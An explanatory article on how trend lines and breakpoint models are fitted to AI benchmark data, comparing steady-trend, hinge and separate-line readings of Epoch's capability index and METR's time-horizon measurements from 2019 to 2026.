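# Trend fitting and the detection of step changes in AI benchmark progress

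## Benchmark scores as a time series, and what a trend line assumes

Trend fitting means plotting AI models' benchmark results against their release dates, drawing a line or curve through the points, and using its slope to estimate the rate of progress. A step change is a departure from that line in which either the scores jump and then continue at the old rate, or the rate itself changes. Forecasters extend these lines into the future, so missing a step change, or seeing one that isn't there, leads to errors in their forecasts. Some researchers also expect progress to speed up once AI systems do much of AI research, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents its method partly as a way to detect such a speed-up.

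Analysts have read the data from 2019 to 2026 in at least four ways. Some see one steady trend, others see a faster slope since 2024, and others see a further jump or acceleration in 2026. It is also possible to draw a smooth curve with no break through the same points. Much of this disagreement is statistical, and it starts with what each point represents.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, so it lies between 0% and 100%.

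A benchmark distinguishes well between models only in the middle of its range. The best models eventually reach the top, where further improvement no longer shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, says this saturation usually takes one to three years. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande. Differences are also hidden at the bottom of the range. Two much earlier OpenAI models, the first GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, they note, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Epoch AI observes that models pass through the informative middle so quickly that no single benchmark shows whether progress over many years has sped up or slowed down.

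Two measures get around this and span several years. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch estimates from results on many benchmarks. It rests on the equation that Ho and colleagues proposed:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It serves as the link function, which converts an estimated ability into an expected score. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML; at 150 the figures are 72% and 59%.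 Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

By the same equation, an expected score of p rises by α·p·(1 − p) per point of ability, so gains shrink as a benchmark saturates. On ARC-AGI, one extra ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to the score of a model at 50%, 1 percentage point at 95%, and 0.2 at 99%. Noise can therefore easily hide a real improvement near the top of the range.

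The equation doesn't fix the units. Its predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes. Epoch AI removes this freedom by setting two models by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI value therefore means nothing in isolation, and neither does a trend slope in points per year. Epoch AI explains that comparisons are meaningful, either between models or between the slopes of two periods.

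Ho and colleagues estimated all the unknowns together by least squares (the same principle as the line fitting described below), using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. The method still works because two models that never took the same test can each share tests with a third. Epoch has since switched the index to a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. In the new version, the noise in a score can shrink as the expected score nears 0% or 100%. The model cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes those to 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is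 sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the index is sensitive to this choice.

The main simplifying assumption is that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is false but adopt it for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse than predicted on a multimodal one, where Gemini models did better than predicted. GPT-6 Astra, the newest record-holder, has an overall ECI of 166, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A trend in the ECI is a trend in an average, and the mix of benchmarks behind that average changes over the years.

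One feature of the design matters a great deal for trend fitting. Neither version of the model contains any dates, or any information about computing power. If the estimated abilities then line up roughly straight against time, the estimation did not put the line there by assuming one. (The choice of link function could still bend or straighten it.)

### The time horizon

The other long-running measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and records each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

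probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log L)))

L is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When L equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

The form is the same as for the ECI, with log h in place of ability and log L in place of difficulty, but METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch infers it from the pattern of scores. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 5 hours to 10.

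METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, calculated from the same curve. If β were 0.7 per doubling of task length (an invented figure), the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Neither horizon is the length of job one can safely hand over to the model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks with mechanical scoring are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. This objection concerns what the horizon represents, and the statistical questions about its trend remain whether or not Naam is right.

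The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and the line accounts for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). When Epoch launched the ECI, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Steady growth in ECI points therefore goes with exponential growth in task length, so "linear" and "exponential" progress can describe the same models.

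### The frontier series

Most trend fits leave out the majority of models and use only the frontier series, which consists of models that scored higher than every earlier release. The series is therefore a running maximum. In one edition of Epoch AI's index, which reaches back before 2023, 17 of 149 models set a record. A later edition, with data as of 1 September 2026, starts in 2023 and has 18 records, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

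The table below shows seven of the records, spread over the whole period, so the gain in a row may combine the gains from several records. The value for GPT-3.5 comes from the older edition of the index and the rest from the newer one. Values shift a little between editions because Epoch refits the whole index when new scores arrive. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is therefore calculated within the older edition, where GPT-4's value is 125.80.

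| Record | Release date | ECI | Days since row above | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.62 | | | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 364 | 7.18 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 352 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 196 | 10.13 | 18.9 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 96 | 6.03 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 233 | 7.33 | 11.5 |
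| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 306 | 12.48 | 14.9 |

The latest record is GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, in September 2026. Lee's figure for Astra is rounded and comes from another edition, so subtracting Claude Fable 5's score from it would be unsafe. But GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by construction, so Astra is 16 points above it, about thirteen months later.

The rates in the last column run from 0.3 to 22.9 points per year, and neither extreme is a reliable measure of the speed of AI progress. The full list of records is no smoother. It has 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which lasted between 16 and 352 days and brought gains of 0.29 to 6.64 points. Two of them, o1-mini and o1, account for 12.67 of the 36.29 points gained, more than a third. Both are early reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering.

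The way a dataset records model versions also affects which models enter the series. The older edition has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.32, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not set a record when Anthropic released it that June. The newer edition lists the May and September versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro separately, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet joins the series.

### One equation for four histories

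A single equation covers a steady trend and the two simplest kinds of break:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + d·1(t ≥ τ) + error

The score is y and the release date is t, in years. The intercept a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope. The breakpoint τ is the date when the trend may change. The term max(0, t − τ) is 0 before the breakpoint and equals the number of years since the breakpoint after it. The term 1(t ≥ τ) is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 from then on.

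Before τ, both extra terms are zero and the line is a + b·t. From τ onward, it is a + b·t + c·(t − τ) + d, so the slope is b + c and the line is shifted up by d. If c and d are both zero, the trend is steady throughout. If only d is nonzero, the trend has a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate. If only c is nonzero, it has a slope change, a lasting change in the rate with no jump at τ. A trend can have both. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, gives the new rate as a multiple of the old one.

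A level shift and a slope change can be hard to tell apart in a short series. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier starts at 130 and rises by 10 points a year, and that a break occurs after exactly one year. Three months after the break, a level shift of 5 points puts the frontier at 147.5, and a slope change of 5 points per year puts it at 143.75. One year after the break, both put it at 155. After two years, the slope change is ahead, 170 to 165. In general, the two lines cross when c·(t − τ) equals d, and an analyst whose few noisy records fall mostly around the crossing has almost no evidence for choosing between them.

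For the time horizon, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so b is the number of doublings per year and the doubling time in months is 12/b. A level shift permanently multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, while a slope change alters the doubling time. Epoch reproduces METR values of 5.36 minutes for GPT-4 and 137.32 minutes for GPT-5 (METR has since revised its figures). The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 25.6, or 4.7 doublings, in 877 days, an average doubling time of about 187 days. This average uses only the two end points, so it doesn't show whether the pace changed between them.

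### Fitting the line

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the standard way to choose the numbers a, b, c and d. Each score has a residual, which is the gap between that score and the line, and OLS picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling. It also gives large gaps more weight, so a residual of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a residual of 1. The calculation is routine when the date τ is fixed in advance, but when τ is unknown the analyst has to try many dates and keep the one that fits best, as Epoch did to arrive at April 2024.

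For a single straight line the slope has a simple formula. Write t̄ and ȳ for the average date and the average score:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Epoch fitted such a line to the 13 records that reasoning models set from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and found a rise of 14 points per year. Subtracting the published trend from the scores leaves a residual of −0.07 points for GPT-5, which is almost exactly on the line. The model o3, which held the record before o3-pro, is 1.4 points above the line, GPT-5 Pro is about 2.2 points below it, and GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.6 points above it.

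The scatter of the residuals also yields the slope's standard error, the usual measure of how far the estimated slope might be from the true one. It equals s / √Σ(t − t̄)², where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by the number of points minus two, so it grows with more scatter and shrinks with a longer span of dates. For the 13 records, s is about 1.2 points and the standard error about 0.6 points per year, which gives a conventional 95% interval of roughly 12.8 to 15.6 points per year. Epoch instead computes the interval on its own chart by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index.

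An interval of 12.8 to 15.6 looks impressively tight for 13 points. It deserves belief only if four assumptions hold, at least roughly.

Fitting a trend line assumes that the line has the same shape as the true path. If the path bends or breaks, a single slope averages over different periods and may describe none of them. This assumption is doubtful for benchmark data because the top score barely moved in the year after GPT-4 and then rose 16 points in under ten months.

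The errors must be independent, so knowing that one model scored above the line doesn't help predict where the next will fall relative to it. Record scores are unlikely to meet this condition, because successive records often come from the same developer and model family, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and each record must by definition beat the last.

The errors must also have constant variance, because OLS gives every point equal weight. In the newer edition, however, the 90% interval is more than 9 points wide for GPT-4 and less than 4 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixed its value by hand.

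If the trend line has the right shape, errors that are not independent or do not have constant variance usually leave the estimated slope unbiased but make its standard error unreliable. When the errors are positively correlated, the standard error tends to be too small. The fourth assumption is that the errors do not drift, so after a score above the line, later scores should return towards it. In benchmark data, an unexpected advance tends to persist because its developer builds the next model on it and competitors copy the technique, so one advance can raise every later score in the series.

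## The case for one steady trend

The simplest reading of the data is that the best models have improved by the same factor every year since 2019. Individual models fall above or below the trend line, and several in a row above it can look like a change in the trend even though the underlying rate is constant. On this reading, c and d in the equation above are both zero, and any apparent acceleration is either noise or a result of where the analyst starts the fit.

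### METR's seven-month line

The main evidence is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) and later added newer models. Their series has 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. To cover that range of ability, they pooled 170 tasks. They wrote 66 themselves, each a single step of software work that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and 7 are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, and each model tried each task about eight times.

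Kwa and colleagues used ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, which is growth of 3.4 times a year. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings.

The 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days. It comes from a bootstrap, which recalculated the doubling time 10,000 times on resampled task families, tasks and attempts. An unusually easy draw of tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the slope much the same, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. But the bootstrap uses the same 12 models throughout, so the interval doesn't reflect how the slope might differ with other models.

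Growth in 2024 and 2025 looked faster than before, but only seven frontier models came out in those years, and Kwa and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was noise. The newest model, o3, was well above the long-run line, with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a model on the old trend would deviate that far about 6 times in 1,000. The chance that at least one of 12 independent models would deviate that far is about 7%, but o3 was the natural one to check because it was the newest. Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

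### Why one line might be enough

A steady exponential has two parameters, a height and a slope. A slope change adds at least two more, its size and date, and with only 12 data points these can easily fit noise. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, which can bend upwards on a log scale, and a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. They rejected both as likely to overfit, since the plain exponential already had an R² of at least 0.96.

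That R² is weaker evidence than it looks. If 13 invented models are spaced evenly over six years, with no noise, and the rate of progress doubles for the last year and a half, a single straight line still fits them with an R² of 0.98. When a series rises by many doublings, a straight line fitted to it will almost always explain most of the variation, whether or not the trend has a break.

A better argument comes from a test on older models. Kwa and colleagues at first had data only for models from 2023 onwards, on tasks of a minute or more. The trend fitted to those tasks for models from 2023 to 2025 has a doubling time of 172 days, and extending it backwards roughly matches the earlier models. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the difference between doubling times of 172 and 207 days amounts to a factor of less than three, while the series covers a factor of thousands.

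The early half of the line is its weakest part because it rests on three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which failed almost everything except the very short tasks. Later models all have horizons of minutes or hours, and those horizons depend mostly on HCAST and RE-Bench. The line therefore switches from one kind of task to another in about 2023, close to the suspected break. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump where the two kinds meet. A mismatch between them could create a bend in the line or hide one.

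Fast growth measured over a short period has also failed to last before. Amodei and Hernandez found in 2018 that the computing power used in AI training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for the period since GPT-2, or growth of 2.3 to 4 times a year. The comparison is rough because such studies differ in which models they count. Sevilla and colleagues did find a real break around 2010, when the growth of training compute sped up at the start of the deep learning era.

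A trend fitted to a short window can be unstable, as the 2024 data show. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days for that year's models using all their tasks, but about three months in earlier exploratory work that left out the very short ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source software, the doubling time was about 70 days for models from late 2023 and 2024, although the time estimates for its easier tasks were probably too low, which makes growth look faster. A doubling time that varies this much with the choice of tasks is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

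A single model's results can mislead in the same way. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was far above the previous record. But its 80% horizon was around half an hour, almost the same as that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month. The post *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued from this that people were reading too much into one point. The objection has some merit, because the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at almost the same rate in the original series.

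### The same models from three start dates

In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14, though people had been timed on only 5 of the 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and reported the trend from three start dates. The yearly growth factors below are 2^(365 / doubling time in days), and the brackets show METR's 95% intervals where it gave them.

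| Start of window | Doubling time, original tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 3.6× | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 4.6× | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 10.2× | 88.6 days | 17.4× |

The assumed doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. Going from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 to a working month of 167 hours requires about eight doublings, which would take 4.3 years at 196.5 days per doubling and 1.9 years at 88.6.

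Supporters of a steady trend can point first to the top row, which barely moved when the tasks changed. However, METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new full series uses their old values. The shorter windows moved a lot. The estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. The measured gain between them therefore grew from 5.1 doublings to 6.5, even though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so track a slightly different trend.

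It is also tempting to read the falling doubling times in the right-hand half of the table as three separate pieces of evidence. They aren't, because every model since 2024 is in all three windows. Split a series into an early and a late group, and the OLS slope of the whole is a weighted average:

b = (S₁b₁ + S₂b₂ + B·m) / (S₁ + S₂ + B)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the slopes within the early and late groups, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared deviations of the dates within each group. The line joining the two groups' average points has slope m. The weight of this slope, B, is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the squared gap between the groups' average dates, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models in each group. If a few recent models score high by luck, b₂ rises, and so does every slope calculated from it. The slope over the shortest window changes most, because that window has the least other data to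 offset the lucky scores. With evenly spaced models and equal scatter, the slope's standard error is about five times as large when the window is one third as long.

The overlap can also weaken the case for a steady trend. If there was a real break in 2024, the full-series slope includes some of the faster growth, so comparing 88.6 days with 196.5 understates the change. Comparing the slope before 2024 with the slope after it avoids this problem.

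Choosing the start date after looking at the chart adds bias. People tend to pick a start just after a flat stretch, when scores are low for their date, and a low first point makes the fitted line steeper. Suppose five models come out half a year apart and the true doubling time is six months. If the first model is one doubling below the trend, OLS gives a doubling time of five months. Trying several start dates and keeping the most striking result increases the bias, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. If five independent estimates of the rate each had a standard error of 0.5 doublings a year, the largest would be about 0.6 too high on average. Overlapping windows give correlated estimates, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

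In METR's data, the choice of start date can change the doubling time considerably. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the time horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. Measured to the same endpoint from o3, which was released seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 121 minutes, the doubling time is 158 days.

### What noise and start dates have to explain

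Hindsight can't explain all of the apparent speedup. Kwa and colleagues had singled out 2024 as a start date by the spring of 2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 existed, so later models were a partly fair test of that choice. The horizon kept growing faster than the long-run rate. Even the slower of the two calculations above, which starts at o3, gives a doubling time of 158 days, compared with 196.5 days for the long-run trend.

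METR's intervals have also become harder to reconcile with one trend. On the original tasks, the interval for the window since 2023 included the full-series doubling time. On the new tasks, the interval runs from 107 to 161 days and excludes the full-series doubling time. This exclusion is weaker evidence than it appears, because these intervals also leave out the uncertainty from having few models. Poleg, who charts METR's results file on the website *Old/New*, lists later fits with data up to April 2026, which give doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. The full-series figure has fallen slowly from 207 days and is still inside the original interval.

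Broader measures give the steady view some support. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed to a graph by Naam that showed Claude Mythos Preview not far off trend on the ECI, although the model's time horizon had just caused alarm. WeirdML scores show no acceleration either. But Mythos could be close to the recent ECI trend whether or not that trend became steeper in 2024.

Evidence from inside Anthropic is harder to reconcile with one steady trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check much of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's main estimate that, since October 2025, scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an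 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the frontier, which would leave the industry's trend unchanged. But a slow baseline is harder to argue for when time horizons were growing faster than their long-run average for much of 2023 to 2025.

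METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though apparently no longer at seven months per doubling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and, for GPT-6 Astra, a horizon of about one working week. If 3.6 months describes the years since 2024, growth was slower than the 88.6-day doubling time in the January table implied, which would be expected if the short window had exaggerated the rate. If it describes the whole series, the doubling time is about half the old estimate of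 seven months.

A rough check is to start from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and let the horizon double every 196.5 days.

| Model | Release | Horizon on a steady trend | Reported horizon | Reported ÷ steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.9 hours | 5.3 hours | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.4 hours | about 12 hours | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.1 hours | about 40 hours | 8 |

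These figures are open to several objections. METR's original tasks put Claude Opus 4.5 only 1.6 times above a steady trend from GPT-4, well within the margin of error. A correction that METR described in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet tell whether the latest acceleration was real. The Astra figure is second-hand and comes from a newer set of tasks. Starting the trend from GPT-2 instead of GPT-4 would raise the horizon it predicts for Astra to about 9 hours, but the reported figure would still be more than four times higher. Random errors around a steady trend should put some later models below the line, but these three are all above it, by a growing factor.

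## The case for a faster slope since 2024

When one model after another scores above a steady trend, the natural next step is to fit a line with one bend and find the best date for the bend. Epoch AI did this for the ECI in December 2025 and found that the best date was in April 2024, when the slope nearly doubled from about 8 points a year to about 15. The best argument for the steeper line is that later models have stayed close to it. It is harder to say what happened in 2024, because a bend and a jump look much alike in a short series but suggest different causes.

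### Fitting a line with one bend

The public index leaves out models from before 2023, so Epoch first had to extend it. Epoch included earlier models with as few as three benchmark scores, instead of the usual four, and ended up with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The extra data barely changed the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd. The 17 record-setting models run from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro.

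To these 17 points Epoch fitted a hinge, which consists of two straight segments that meet at the breakpoint. It is the general trend equation with the level shift d set to zero:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + error

Epoch found τ by trying 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in the series. For each candidate, it fitted a, b and c together by OLS, then kept the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Excluding the ends of the series prevents the bend from fitting just one or two records there.

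The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The slope ratio is 1.85, an 85% increase, although Epoch's headline gives the acceleration as 90%. The exact day means little, even though the candidate dates were less than a third of a day apart. GPT-4 Turbo set a record on 9 April, and the fit gets worse if the breakpoint moves away from that release in either direction, so the estimated date depends partly on OpenAI's release schedule.

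Epoch originally fitted the two segments separately, then moved the later one up or down until they met. After feedback that this gives a worse fit than necessary, it fitted both segments at once, as described above. This changed the slopes by about 0.1 and moved the break by one day.

Adding a bend can never make the fit worse, so a fair comparison must penalize the extra parameters. AIC does so with the formula n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where n is the number of points, RSS the residual sum of squares and k the number of parameters. BIC replaces 2k with k·ln(n). A single line has two parameters and gives an RSS of about 237. The hinge has four (a height, two slopes and a date) and gives about 138. AIC falls from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, so the hinge does better on both, though this leaves open how strong the evidence from 17 points is.

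Epoch also resampled the data with replacement and refitted the hinge each time. The 90% intervals from this bootstrap are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio. The interval for the break date is wide, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. When Epoch resampled the 17 records themselves 2,000 times, the hinge beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

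### The weak half of the fit

Only six records come before the break, and four of them fall within the first 97 days. The top score rose by 14.6 points between Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022, then by 8 points over the next two years, up to Claude 3 Opus, so no straight line fits these records well. Based on Epoch's table, GPT-3.5 is 6.5 points above the fitted hinge, GPT-4 is 5.3 above it and Gopher is 5.9 below it. The six early records account for 111 of the total RSS of 138.

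Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. The interval for GPT-3.5, for example, runs from 104 to 122. Epoch says that dropping those years doesn't substantially change the conclusions. But dropping them leaves only two records before April 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are less than a point apart. The estimate of 8.3 points a year is therefore much less certain than the 15.5 for the later period.

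GPT-4's long lead may also exaggerate the speed-up in 2024. It held the top of the index for about a year, whereas no later model had held it for much more than three months when The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* appeared. The article describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch. If OpenAI was simply far ahead in March 2023, the top score stayed flat for the next year because rivals needed time to catch up, and the field as a whole may have been improving throughout. Their catching up could explain a few quick gains in the spring and summer of 2024, but hardly two further years of growth at about 15 points a year.

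### How the bend has held up

An earlier fit by Ho and colleagues gave almost the same result. It also found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 in their own units, a ratio of 1.95. On the ECI scale, those slopes are roughly 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. This agreement is unsurprising, since the ECI grew out of their work and uses much the same benchmark data.

METR's time horizons are a better check because they are based on different tasks and a different measure of difficulty. Epoch ran its search on them too and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. A 40% steeper slope on a log scale would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The acceleration is smaller than in the ECI and comes half a year later. It is only partly independent support for the ECI result, since many of the same models are in both series.

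The most convincing test uses models that didn't exist when Epoch fitted the hinge. The single line fitted to the 17 records gives a score of 156.9 when extended to 9 June 2026, and the hinge gives 162.9. Claude Fable 5, which came out that day, scored 162.5. For 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the single line gives 159.5 and the hinge 166.6. Astra scored 166. If the frontier had kept rising at the old rate of 8.3 points a year, it would have reached about 149 by then, a score GPT-5 had passed thirteen months earlier.

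These extrapolations use the table from December 2025, while the later scores come from newer editions of the index. The comparison is still reasonable because every edition fixes the scores of the same two models. A single line could be refitted to include the new records, but the line fitted to the December 2025 table would not have predicted them.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

A hinge changes the slope of the whole frontier on one date. An alternative is to fit one line to reasoning models and another to all other models, which allows a jump as well as a change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures, and this pair of lines did best on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

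The exception was the index built from WeirdML, where a single line fitted best. Epoch suggests the test's unusual conditions may be responsible. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent training at that kind of work. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so any break would have been hard to detect.

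Epoch AI updated the comparison for the ECI with data as of 1 September 2026 and found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch classed every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. It then calculated a separate running maximum for each group. The one for non-reasoning models has 10 records.

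The two series overlap for more than five months, so they can be compared on the same date. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the other line is at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap is an estimate of the jump.

However, the non-reasoning record barely moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and then rose by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5, so a straight line rising 6 points a year describes it poorly. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above that line, Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 below it, and later models climb steadily relative to it until GPT-4.5 is 2.1 above. Models without long chains of reasoning were also improving quickly in 2024, perhaps because they were trained better or because they were making up for the flat year after GPT-4. Anyone who attributes the whole speed-up to reasoning has to explain these gains.

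### Why the break comes before the first reasoning model

In the hinge fit, the slope changes on 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the latest date in the interval, 19 August, is before their release. On the face of it, reasoning models can't have caused a change that began before they existed, or at least before anyone outside OpenAI could test them.

The answer may lie in the shape of the fitted line. Suppose the frontier follows the line a + b·t until a date T. It then jumps by J points and its slope rises by Δb, so that it follows

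a + b·t + J + Δb·(t − T)

If you extend this new line backwards, it meets the old one where J + Δb·(t − T) = 0, which gives

t = T − J/Δb

If scores jump by about 4 points at time T and the slope rises by 8 points a year, from 6 to 14, the lines fitted before and after the jump cross 4/8 of a year, or six months, before T. With T in September 2024, they cross in mid-March. Using the 4.7-point gap between Epoch's two fitted lines moves the crossing to February, about seven months before T. These dates are calculated from published slopes, and Epoch doesn't report a crossing date. Both are within about two months of the estimated break.

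A continuous hinge can make a jump at T look like an earlier change of slope. Its two segments have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump, and the closest approximation starts the steep segment too soon. Nothing changed at the point where the upper and lower lines cross, because no model was on the upper line until T and the records just before T were still on the lower one. The records between the crossing point and T shift the fitted bend later, so it will often fall between the two.

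The table below compares four descriptions of Epoch's 17 records. The first two rows match Epoch's fits. The other two are calculated from Epoch's table, with the date of the change set by hand to the release of o1-mini.

| Description | Slope before | Slope after | Jump | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 10.9 | none | 237 |
| Hinge, 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | none | 138 |
| Hinge, 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | none | 159 |
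| Separate lines, 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 133 |

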